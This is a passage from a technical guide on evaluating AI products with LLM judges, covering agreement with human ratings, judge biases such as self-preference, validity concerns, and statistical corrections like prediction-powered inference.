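| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.35 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.87 means the evaluator and the users put 93% of pairs in the same order. A tau of 0.20 means they agree on 60%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. According to Xu and colleagues, more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation, a way of training models, report only AlpacaEval results.

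Some of this drop is unavoidable, because Chatbot Arena's own ranking is least certain for models of similar quality. Part of it also comes from comparing every model with the same opponent. When Xu and colleagues ranked models by how often people preferred them to one fixed opponent, tau with the full Chatbot Arena ranking was below 0.6 for every opponent they tried. It was lowest, at 0.40, for the GPT-4 version that AlpacaEval uses. If the opponent is much stronger than two systems, both lose nearly every comparison, so their scores can't show which is better.

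Single comparisons also become less stable when the answers are alike. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 judge models on pairs of answers to 650 questions, presenting each pair in both orders. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 7% of pairs and GPT-5 Chat on 14%. When one model had written all the answers, all 13 judges became less consistent, and these two rates rose to 25% and 44%.

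To check for this, a team can have people compare answers from two recent versions of its product, then see whether the judge makes the same choices. Ratings of answers from only one version cannot show whether the judge can tell versions apart.

### Newer systems and newer judges

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuned judges, which are models trained further on examples of verdicts. They tested how well these judges assess answers from models newer than those that produced their training answers. They trained three models, each in three ways, to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. The training answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The test added answers from newer models that solved 42% to 50%.

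All nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on newer answers raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The three judges trained with direct preference optimisation all gained more from retraining than they had lost, so the newer answers were not simply harder to judge. The retrained judges also did nearly as well on the old answers as the judges they replaced, and sometimes better.

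New questions caused larger losses than new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did worse on questions that weren't in their training data than on new answers to familiar questions, by as much as 10.2 points. These judges were fairly small and specially trained, so the exact losses may not apply to a large general model that is prompted to judge. But a team that repeatedly revises a prompt on the same 100 questions runs a similar risk. It should reserve whole questions for the final test, not just some of the answers to each.

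Elicit advises using the most powerful model available as the judge, since evaluations rarely run often enough for cost to matter much. But in 2024 it still used an older GPT-4 version for its own extraction judge, because switching would have required a new meta-evaluation and made scores less comparable.

Suppose the old judge passed 90% of answers in June and a new judge passes 93% in July. The three extra points could come from a better product or a more lenient judge. If the team has kept the June answers, it can run the new judge on them. If that judge passes 93% of the June answers too, the product has probably not improved. The team can also reuse the human ratings of those answers, so it needs fewer new ratings to validate the new judge.

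The old prompt still may not suit the new judge. Farzi (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, notes that small changes in a prompt's wording can produce drastically different verdicts, and that this sensitivity varies between model families and versions. But keeping the old judge makes it less useful as the product moves on to harder questions, because judges grade poorly on questions they can't answer, as the experiments with finance questions showed. Elicit's choice made sense for extraction, where the judge has a reference answer and needs little knowledge of its own, but it would be riskier for a judge without references.

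### Self-preference

When a team changes the model behind a product, the new model may also come from the same family as the judge. If the team validated the judge on a product that used another company's model, the earlier ratings can't show whether the judge favours models from its own family.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, used 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages to measure how much more often a judge preferred an answer from its own model or family than human annotators and unrelated judges did. In nine of twelve combinations of judge and related model, the excess was between 5.2 and 11.0 percentage points, and it was largest for GPT-5 judging answers by an early GPT-4. But GPT-4o mini, which favoured its own answers by 10.0 points, preferred the early GPT-4's answers 7.0 points less often than the humans and unrelated judges did, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly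 disfavoured its own answers.

Figures like these can overstate the bias. A judge that answered a question wrongly may not see why its answer is wrong, and might choose the same answer whoever had written it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two causes by replacing the judge's own bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question:

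self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

In both cases the judge compares the worse answer with the same better one. If the judge is merely confused, the two probabilities should be about equal. The table gives some results on AlpacaEval's questions, where a majority of three unrelated models decided which answer was better.

| Judge | Picks its own worse answer | Self-preference after the correction |
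|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest Qwen model was guessing and had no measurable bias. The largest of the three made fewer mistakes, but about half of them came from favouring its own answers. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments and found that, across these experiments and 16 models, confusion explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

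Self-preference is therefore real but often smaller than it looks, and the right remedy depends on why a judge makes mistakes. Using a judge from a different company can remove self-preference, but a judge that can't tell which answer is correct needs a reference answer or a more capable replacement. Elicit reports that it occasionally got more trustworthy results by having an Anthropic model grade an OpenAI model, or the reverse. But using a different provider does not guarantee independent mistakes. In *PRIMEAPE*, agreement between judges from the same family was barely higher than between judges from different families, with an average kappa of 0.30 against 0.29.

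### Single verdicts

A judge can rank systems well and still get many individual answers wrong, because errors that affect all systems equally leave the ranking unchanged. Farzi reports that language models that grade search results regularly reach a tau above 0.9 with the human ranking of search systems, but their kappa with people on individual results is only 0.40. Such a judge may be good enough for choosing a search engine, but not for deciding whether a product should show a user a particular answer.

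Many developers ask several judges and take the majority verdict. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested panels of 5 to 17 judges on five sets of questions. The majority was wrong on 19% of items in the best case and 37% in the worst. It was wrong on 34% of Chatbot Arena comparisons, but the "right" answer there is one user's preference, so some of these errors are differences of taste. The majority was also wrong on 23% of items from MMLU, which have objectively correct answers.

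Extra judges add little when they all make the same mistakes. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges agreed with each other more than with people, with an average kappa of 0.46 versus 0.28. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator gave a different one. The five judges' majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge.

Ba and colleagues developed a risk score that picks out doubtful verdicts without any human labels. It combines three warning signs: the panel as a whole leans only weakly towards one answer (U), individual judges are unsure or differ from what the other judges' verdicts predict (C), and verdicts shift when the order of the answers or the wording of the instructions changes (S). Each sign becomes a percentile z between 0 and 1, and the score is

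risk = 1 − [(1 − z_U)(1 − z_C)(1 − z_S)]^(1/3)

For one item, the percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gives a risk of 0.79. The panel split 60 to 40 and was wrong. In another case, all the judges chose the answer that the user had rejected. Counting votes would have shown no problem, but the verdicts were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers, and the risk was 0.97.

Averaged over the five sets, the judges' majority verdict was wrong on 27% of all items, but on only 15% of the half with the lowest risk scores. Choosing that half by a simpler score based on the judges' average confidence would have left 17% wrong. The method is therefore useful for deciding which verdicts people should review first, but the remaining verdicts are not safe, since about one in seven was still wrong.

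A judge's written explanation is weaker evidence for its verdict than it looks. Mikhailov and colleagues asked people which answer each explanation favoured, without showing them the question or the answers. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers could still infer that verdict from 87% of the explanations. An explanation that fits the verdict shows that the judge is consistent with itself, but doesn't show that the verdict is right.

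### Other languages

*PRIMEAPE* also tests whether a judge that works in one language works in another. It covers English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. A person compared each pair of answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. Twelve LLM judges, all from 2025 or earlier, did the same.

The average scores hid some severe failures. On safety in Yoruba, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models agreed with human annotators only 6% of the time. The annotators had called most pairs equally safe, but these judges almost always picked a winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge on average, agreed with people on 68.8% of verdicts. Always giving the most common human verdict would have scored 66.0%, higher than the other eleven judges.

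No judge was best for every language and criterion. Gemini 2.5 Pro led in 12 of the 35 combinations, and eight other judges led in the rest. The best judge also depended on the prompt, as the same judge came first with all three prompts in only 4 combinations. A developer who picks a judge by testing in English with one prompt can't assume it is also the best one for Urdu.

It is less clear how much of the variation comes from language. English had more questions than the other languages, and its answers came mostly from older models. Only one person labelled each pair before a second person reviewed the label. Annotators called the answers equally natural in 95% of French pairs but only 2.5% of Hindi ones. The texts are unlikely to have differed that much, so the French and Hindi annotators probably had different ideas of when to declare a tie. A judge that picked a winner in French would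 lose marks even if its choice was sensible. Agreement was highest in Hindi, where ties were rare, rather than in English.

A team therefore can't conclude from the benchmark that its judge will fail in French or succeed in Hindi. But it gives the team good reason to collect ratings in each language its product supports, from at least two people who have agreed on when to call a tie.

### Reliability and validity

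Treating all these as problems assumes that agreement with people is the right target. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) question this assumption using measurement theory, which social scientists apply to concepts that are hard to measure, such as intelligence or democracy. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result, and valid if it reflects the concept it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much is reliable but not valid.

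Agreement between a judge and human ratings shows convergent validity, which means that two measures of the same thing give similar results. It does not show that the judge covers everything that matters (content validity), can tell one quality from another (discriminant validity), or gives scores that predict anything useful (predictive validity). Chehbouni and colleagues cite studies in which judges confused fluency with relevance, and another in which small changes to harmful answers made safety judges classify up to 100% of them as harmless. A judge could have this weakness even if it agreed well with people on ordinary answers.

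Even convergent validity means little if the human ratings are poor. Chehbouni and colleagues show this with SummEval, a collection of rated summaries that researchers often use to test judges. The human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5, based on whether each sentence was well written and grammatical. One group of researchers asked its judge to score grammar, spelling and word choice from 1 to 3. A second used the original definition but described the lowest mark as "disfluency", which is a speech disorder. A third asked which summary was more fluent. All three compared their judges with the same human scores, so a high correlation would not show which idea of fluency the judge was using.

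Much of this criticism also applies to human evaluation. If people can't agree on what fluency means, replacing the judge with people will not help. A team that tests its own product can also avoid some of the problems that Chehbouni and colleagues found in published research. It can give human raters and the judge the same written criteria, and use private answers that the judge model has not seen in training. It can test predictive validity by checking whether users more often correct or complain about answers the judge failed than answers it passed. For a narrow task such as extracting a dose, there is little doubt about what "accurate" means.

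Chehbouni and colleagues accept that LLM judges can be valuable if developers use them properly, for example to spare people from rating traumatic material. Their criticism is stronger against general claims that a judge can replace people than against a judge that a team has tested for one well-defined purpose. But a developer who reports only an agreement rate has not answered that criticism, because readers can't tell from the rate what the raters were asked or what they overlooked.

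### Answers that people cannot assess

Human ratings are useful only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate-level students compare pairs of answers to 50 of the study's questions. Each pair was shown in both orders, with a different student judging each order. The students' verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones, where one model had written both answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that human annotation may not be a reliable gold standard.

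The human figure for hard pairs is not comparable with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25%, though it looks worse. It measures how often two people disagreed, while the 25% measures how often one model contradicted itself. In some of the hard pairs, it may also be that neither answer was better.

Feng and colleagues propose testing judges for consistency instead, which needs no human ratings and costs under $7 for a full run. Suppose a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. At least one of these verdicts must be wrong, so counting such contradictions gives a minimum number of errors. Across 13 judges, those with more contradictions also made more errors on questions with known labels. The test can therefore rule out a bad judge when experts are unavailable. But it gives no maximum number of errors, so it can't show that a judge is good. A judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict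 itself and would get a perfect score, however bad its choices.

Raters who agree can still all miss the same errors. Suppose 100 of a product's answers are wrong, but the raters notice only 60 because the other 40 contain mistakes that only a specialist would spot. If the judge rejects 54 of the 60 and none of the 40, its measured true negative rate is 90%, but its real rate is 54%. The measured rate can also be too low if the judge catches errors that the raters miss. It then loses marks for rejecting wrong answers that the raters passed, much as the models in the rheumatology study at first lost marks for some correct answers.

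Reference answers still depend on scarce expertise, since a specialist has to write them, but they use less of it because the specialist does not have to come back for each new version of the product. This only helps if the question has an answer that the specialist can find, and the repairs to FrontierMath show how hard that can be.

A team can at least find out where its raters lack expertise. If the rating form has a "Not sure" option, like the one in *No Free Labels*, the team can see which topics need a better-qualified rater. It can also use deliberately worsened answers to test raters as well as judges, for example by changing a correct dose from 21 mg to 12 mg and checking whether the raters notice.

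## Correcting a judge's scores with a small set of human ratings

Human ratings can show whether a judge is good enough to use, and they can also correct the score it gives a product. A judge's verdicts on thousands of answers give a precise score that is probably too high or too low, while a few hundred human ratings give a score that is imprecise but unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated samples. A team can combine the two to get an unbiased score that is often more precise than one from the ratings alone.

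"Right" here means equal to the score people would give if they rated every answer. If the raters all miss the same errors, the corrected score won't reflect those errors either.

### Judge bias

Let b be the true share of good answers, p the judge's true positive rate and q its true negative rate. The judge wrongly passes a share 1 − q of the bad answers, which raises the score, and wrongly rejects a share 1 − p of the good ones, which lowers it. The difference is the judge bias:

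judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

Suppose 80% of a product's answers are good, and the judge passes 95% of the good answers and rejects 60% of the bad ones. Wrong passes add 0.40 × 0.20, or 8 points, and wrong rejections take away 0.05 × 0.80, or 4 points. The judge therefore reports 84% instead of 80%, and it agrees with people on 88% of answers. Running the judge on more answers does not correct this error. With 5,000 verdicts, the usual 95% interval runs from 83% to 85%, which excludes the true score.

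The bias depends on the product's quality. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones. This judge overrates any product below about 89% and underrates any product above it. It also shrinks differences between products, because its average score rises by only 0.55 points (p + q − 1) for each point of real improvement. Statisticians call p + q − 1 Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often.

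### Two corrections

If a team knows p and q, it can work backwards from the judge's average to the true score:

b = (judge average + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.55 = 0.80. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend applying it to LLM judges and estimating p and q from human ratings.

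The other correction, prediction-powered inference (PPI), measures the bias directly and does not need p or q. People rate a random sample of the answers, and the judge grades the same sample. If the judge's average on the sample is 0.04 higher than the people's, the team subtracts 0.04 from the judge's average on all the other answers, so an average of 0.84 becomes 0.80.

A refinement, which researchers call PPI++ or power-tuned PPI, gives the judge a weight λ:

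estimate = human average on rated answers + λ × (judge's average on unrated answers − judge's average on rated answers)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 the team ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ratings:

λ = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge)]

Here n is the number of rated answers and N is the number of unrated ones. The covariance is b times the difference between p and the judge's average, or 0.80 × (0.95 − 0.84) = 0.088. The variance of the verdicts is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134. With n = 200 and N = 5,000, the best weight is about 0.63.

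The correction is useful because it can detect a lucky sample. Suppose 165 of the 200 rated answers are good, instead of the expected 160, and the judge passes 171 of the 200. The ratings alone give an estimate of 82.5%. But the judge passed 85.5% of the rated answers and only 84% of the others, which suggests that the rated sample is slightly better than the rest. The corrected estimate is 82.5% + 0.63 × (84% − 85.5%), or about 81.6%, which is closer to the true 80%.

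### What 200 ratings are worth

The benefit of the judge depends on the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human ratings, ρ², which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. In the example it is 0.088² / (0.16 × 0.134), or 0.36. With the best weight, n ratings and N verdicts are as precise as this many ratings without a judge:

n / [1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)]

In the example this figure is 306, so using the judge saves the team about 106 ratings. Even an unlimited number of verdicts from the judge would raise it only to 313. The table compares the methods on this example.

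| Method | 95% margin of error | Equivalent number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings alone | ±5.5 points | 200 |
| Error-rate correction, with p and q estimated from the ratings | ±7.6 points | 106 |
| PPI with full weight on the judge | ±4.9 points | 259 |
| PPI with the best weight | ±4.5 points | 306 |

All four are right on average, or nearly so, but here the error-rate correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. It uses the ratings only to estimate p and q, and discards the most direct evidence of quality, how many of the rated answers were good. The estimate of q also depends on only about 40 bad answers, and dividing by 0.55 magnifies any error in it.

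Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance, which measures how much the corrected score would vary between samples, shows where this uncertainty comes from. Write j for the judge's average, and m₀ and m₁ for the numbers of bad and good answers in the rated sample:

variance = [ j(1 − j)/N + (1 − b)² q(1 − q)/m₀ + b² p(1 − p)/m₁ ] / (p + q − 1)²

The three terms in the numerator are the uncertainties in the judge's average, q and p. To make the confidence interval reliable for small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong one to the counts behind p and q, and adjust the judge's average similarly. In the example, their 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%, while a standard interval from the human ratings alone runs from 74% to 85%.

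Lee and colleagues tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena for six models, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Over 100 random splits of the data, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, so the correction removed the bias and gave a reliable margin of error. But it is more precise than using the same human ratings without a judge only if the judge is accurate enough. By their calculations, none of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was, including Claude Opus 4.6, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval. A judge with equal p and q needs both to be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where the product is right half the time.

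Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for large samples, PPI has a lower variance than the error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect. Using the best weight lowers PPI's variance further, to that of maximum likelihood, a method that chooses the values of b, p and q that make the observed ratings and verdicts most probable.

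They also tried the methods on real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using a random tenth of the votes as the human ratings. The average 90% interval was 76 to 96 points wide with the error-rate correction, which is close to useless. It was 35 to 44 points wide with ordinary PPI and 27 to 30 with the best weight. All of these are wider than an ordinary interval from the ratings alone, which would be at most about 26 points wide with the 41 to 49 ratings in each sample. The judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, often disagreed with the voters, so the methods probably did nothing here except protect against the judges' bias.

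### Agreement and bias

Skipping the correction is unsafe even when the judge agrees with people on most answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with people on a share r of answers, its bias can still be as large as 1 − r in either direction.

The judge is wrong on a share 1 − r of the answers. If all its errors are bad answers that it passed, the score is too high by 1 − r, and if they are all good answers that it rejected, the score is too low by the same amount. This requires only that the product give enough bad or good answers for all the errors to be of one kind. In the example, where the true score is 80%, a judge with 88% agreement could report 92% by passing every good answer and 60% of the bad ones, or 68% by rejecting every bad answer and 15% of the good ones.

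Comparisons are even less safe, because the judge could overrate one system and underrate the other. Agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 24 points for this judge. If two systems are 2 points apart, agreement must exceed 99% on both.

This is a worst case, and most judges make errors in both directions. But a judge that is weaker than the systems it scores can realistically rank them in the wrong order. Suppose each question has only two possible answers, and a judge that gets 80% right marks two systems by whether they match its own answers. The systems get 85% and 90% right, and both are right on every question the judge gets right. The first system matches the judge on the 80% that both get right and the 15% that both get wrong, so it scores 95%. The better system scores only 90%, because it loses a mark on every question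 that it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this on MMLU. Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of the questions correctly, ranked the ten leading models of mid-2024 quite differently from their true order. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made random errors, ranked them almost perfectly. Its errors fell evenly on all the models, and an agreement rate doesn't measure how errors are distributed.

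### The factor-two limit

PPI removes the bias but still requires human ratings. Dorner and colleagues showed that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of human ratings needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives.

The first of the argument's two steps shows that no unbiased method can have lower variance than PPI with the best weight, as long as people rate a random sample and the method uses only the ratings and verdicts, not the questions. Dorner and colleagues calculated the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate, with b, p and q all unknown. It exactly equals the variance of PPI with the best weight. A judge can therefore multiply the value of the ratings by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²).

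The second step shows that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the system's score. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are bad and the judge makes at least 5 errors, each of which is either a bad answer it misses or a good answer it rejects. If it misses 2 bad answers, it catches 3 and must wrongly reject at least 3 good ones. If it catches all 5, it must wrongly reject at least 5. Either way, at least half of its rejections are wrong, so its verdicts cannot correlate closely with the human ratings.

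Dorner and colleagues made this exact by finding the values of b and q at which the correlation peaks. It is highest when the judge catches every bad answer and its agreement equals the system's score. Then ρ² = (2b − 1) / 2b, which is 0.47 if 95% of the answers are good and approaches one half as b approaches 1.

The condition "no more accurate than the system" is easier to meet than it may sound. A judge that passes every answer unread agrees with people at a rate of exactly b, so the limit applies to any judge that does no better than this. When a product is very good, even a capable judge may not beat that rate. The judge in the example agrees with people 88% of the time and the product scores 80%, so this limit does not apply, but a looser one does. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many errors as the product gives bad answers, the human ratings can be worth at most 2/ε times as much.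 Here ε is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6, so the limit is 3.3, though the judge achieves only about 1.6.

If the product improves to 95% and the judge's p and q stay the same, agreement rises to 93%, which is now below the product's score. The squared correlation falls to 0.20, so 200 ratings are equivalent to at most about 250. The correlation falls because there are fewer bad answers to find, so false alarms make up a larger share of the answers the judge flags as bad.

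The measured savings were usually below the limit. On MMLU, the judge answered each question itself and accepted another model's answer if it matched. The multiplier was below two, often far below, for every pair of models except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts helped somewhat more, but the multiplier was still below two for all six models. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of plain verdicts, the multiplier rose slightly and passed two for Llama 3 70B, but it stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges will be more accurate, but so will the systems they grade, and the limit depends on how accurate the judge is relative to the system.

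### Judges with reference answers

Dorner and colleagues exempt tasks where evaluating an answer is much easier than producing one. They do not discuss judges that are given reference answers, but the exemption probably covers many such judges, since comparing two short texts is easier than finding a dose in a long paper.

The results from *LongDS-Bench*, whose judge saw the correct answers, support this inference. They imply a squared correlation of about 0.75, so each human rating, combined with the judge's scores, could be as informative as almost four human ratings alone. The benchmark was also hard for the systems, which helps because there were many wrong answers to catch.

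Even with a reference, the factor-two limit applies again if the judge errs on 2% of comparisons and the product is wrong on only 1% of questions. The correction also cannot correct for a bad reference if the human raters use the same one, because they will make the same mistake as the judge.

### Reusing ratings for another system

A team would like to rate 200 answers once and use those ratings to correct the scores of every later version. This does not generally work with PPI, because the judge's bias changes with the product. Suppose the next version of the example product gives 90% good answers and the judge's p and q stay the same. The judge then rates 89.5% of answers as good. PPI with the old ratings subtracts 4 points and gives 85.5%, or 83.5% with the weight of 0.63. The error-rate correction gives the true rate, (0.895 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 90%.

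Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction for this reason. In their simulation, they fixed the true score at 50% and varied the share of good answers in the rated set from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only the error-rate correction stayed unbiased. It also suits a team that has collected extra bad answers to measure q more precisely, as long as they are typical of bad answers. But if the team chose answers by the judge's verdict, p and q are distorted and need the weights described earlier.

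All of this assumes that p and q stay the same, but a new version of the product can change them. Suppose a second product is also right 80% of the time, but its bad answers are more convincing, so the judge rejects only 40% of them. The judge gives it 88%, a lead of 4 points over the first product. If the team corrects both scores with the first product's rates, the second gets 0.48 / 0.55, or 87%, and its false lead grows to 7 points. The correction divides the error by Youden's J, so the weaker the judge, the more the error grows.

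*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this with real models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma's actual lead on the biology questions was 4.8 points. The table gives its estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
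|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17 to −8) | −11.5 (−17 to −6) |
| Error-rate correction, same rates for both models | −33.0 (−49 to −19) | −21.8 (−34 to −12) |
| Error-rate correction, separate rates for each model | −0.2 (−64 to +53) | −6.6 (−64 to +35) |
| PPI with the best weight, separate ratings for each model | +14.2 (+9 to +20) | +13.3 (+8 to +19) |

With shared rates, the correction made a wrong result much worse and gave an interval that excluded the truth by a wide margin. The judges graded Qwen's answers far more accurately than Gemma's; for Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on Qwen's and 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI identified the right winner but exaggerated its lead, and its intervals also missed the true difference. PPI is unbiased over many random samples, so the particular split into rated and unrated questions may have caused the error, but the result is still a reason to distrust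 any correction when the judge is this poor.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system before sharing the rates, and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check catches the problem in the biology case, but it can miss others. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equal and the differences in J were small enough to be chance, yet the correction with shared rates put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie. The check also requires ratings of answers from every system, which removes much of the saving from sharing rates.

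A team that compares versions of its own product is safer rating a fresh random sample from each version and using PPI, which takes nearly a day of rating each time. Even with 200 ratings per version, the margin for a product like the example would be 4.5 points for each version and about 6 points for the difference between two versions, if the samples are independent. Using the same questions for both versions would usually narrow the margin for the difference, but most weekly changes would probably still be too small to detect.

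### Assuming more about the judge

The factor-two limit covers only unbiased methods that start with no knowledge of p and q. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) give up strict unbiasedness to get a more precise score. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, looks for the most probable values of b, p and q while keeping p and q within set ranges. By default, these ranges are 75% credible intervals calculated from the same human ratings, so they narrow as more ratings come in.

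Shen and colleagues tested it on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a chatbot. Its mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true score) was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI with the best weight and similar methods. A second version grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and estimated separate error rates for each group. Its error was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative. The mean squared error of an ordinary estimate is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, so these reductions are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 40% more ratings. Both reductions were largest when ratings were scarce.

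Knowing the rates from elsewhere would save far more human ratings. By Shen and colleagues' formula, if the team in the example knew p and q exactly, its 200 ratings and 5,000 verdicts would be as good as 2,000 ratings. But no team knows them exactly, and a wrong assumption causes a bias that more data will not remove. If the team assumed that q was 0.70 when it was really 0.60, the error-rate correction would give 83% instead of 80%. If it assumed that p was 0.90 instead of 0.95, it would give 88%. An error in p matters more here because most of the answers are good. The obvious source for these rates is an earlier check of the same judge on another system. That is safe only if the judge grades both systems equally well, and in Fiedler's biology test the judge did not.

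## Tasks with more than one right answer

The corrections in the last section estimate the score that people would give if they rated every answer. This assumes that each answer has one correct rating, which is nearly always true when the answer is a drug dose but often isn't when it is a summary, a business plan or a research report.

Elicit's summaries of abstracts raise two separate problems for evaluation. An abstract can have many good summaries, so a judge that uses one as its reference may mark another as wrong. People can also reasonably disagree about how good a single summary is.

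Suppose a user asks whether ashwagandha helps with tiredness, and the software's summary of the trial is mostly about hormone levels and mentions tiredness only at the end. One careful rater judges the summary relevant to the query because it contains the answer, while another judges it irrelevant because the user has to hunt for the answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term rating indeterminacy for cases like this, where more than one rating of the same answer is reasonable.

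Removing the reference stops the judge from failing a good summary for differing from it, but doesn't settle whether the hormone summary is relevant. If anything, that question matters more, because human ratings are then the only standard for checking the judge, and here they have no single correct value.

### An expert's work as a comparator

Writing several references for each question works when only a few answers are acceptable, as with "participant count". But on the medical questions in *MORQA*, extra references did not always help. Several references can show a judge how much good answers differ, but a good answer may still resemble none of them.

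Another option is to have an expert do the task and then ask whether the expert's work or the system's is better. The system's answer can differ completely from the expert's and still be judged better.

OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional work, uses this method. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take a professional seven hours on average. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's product with the models' versions without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

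Each model produced three versions per task and three experts graded each version, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score of 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the expert's was better and 0.5 for a tie:

agreement = average of (1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|)

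A win paired with a tie therefore counts as half an agreement. By this measure, the automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. This five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would earn at least half an agreement each time and score at least 50%. The experts scored 20.8 points above that floor, and the automated grader scored 15.7 points above it, about three quarters as much.

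The grader performed worst relative to the experts on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which suggests self-preference. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for example because they needed internet access or a programming language other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts as the main graders.

Having another piece of work to compare against helps a judge less than having a reference answer. The judge still has to decide which of two different pieces is better, and that may take as much expertise as grading either one alone.

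The result also depends on the expert who did the task. If that expert was rushed, a model can win with work that no client would accept. And a single verdict combines qualities that a developer may want to measure separately. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 came first and did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5, the runner-up, did especially well on accuracy. A company that cares mostly about correct calculations might have preferred GPT-5.

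As models improve, they may win almost every comparison with human work, and the comparisons will no longer show which model is better. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human work with that of increasingly strong models. The test could then still distinguish between models, but a win would no longer show that a model's work is as good as a professional's.

### The same expert answers used in two ways

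*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, which 47 professionals wrote from cases they had worked on. Evaluators scored each response on five general qualities, checked it against a list of requirements for that question, and ranked all the responses. For 33 questions, the professional who wrote the question also wrote an ideal answer, which two other experts judged blind among the models' responses.

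The expert's answer came first in 74% of these rankings. In the other 26%, at least one evaluator preferred a model's response to the answer the expert considered ideal. A judge that treated the expert's answer as the only right one could have marked down the better response.

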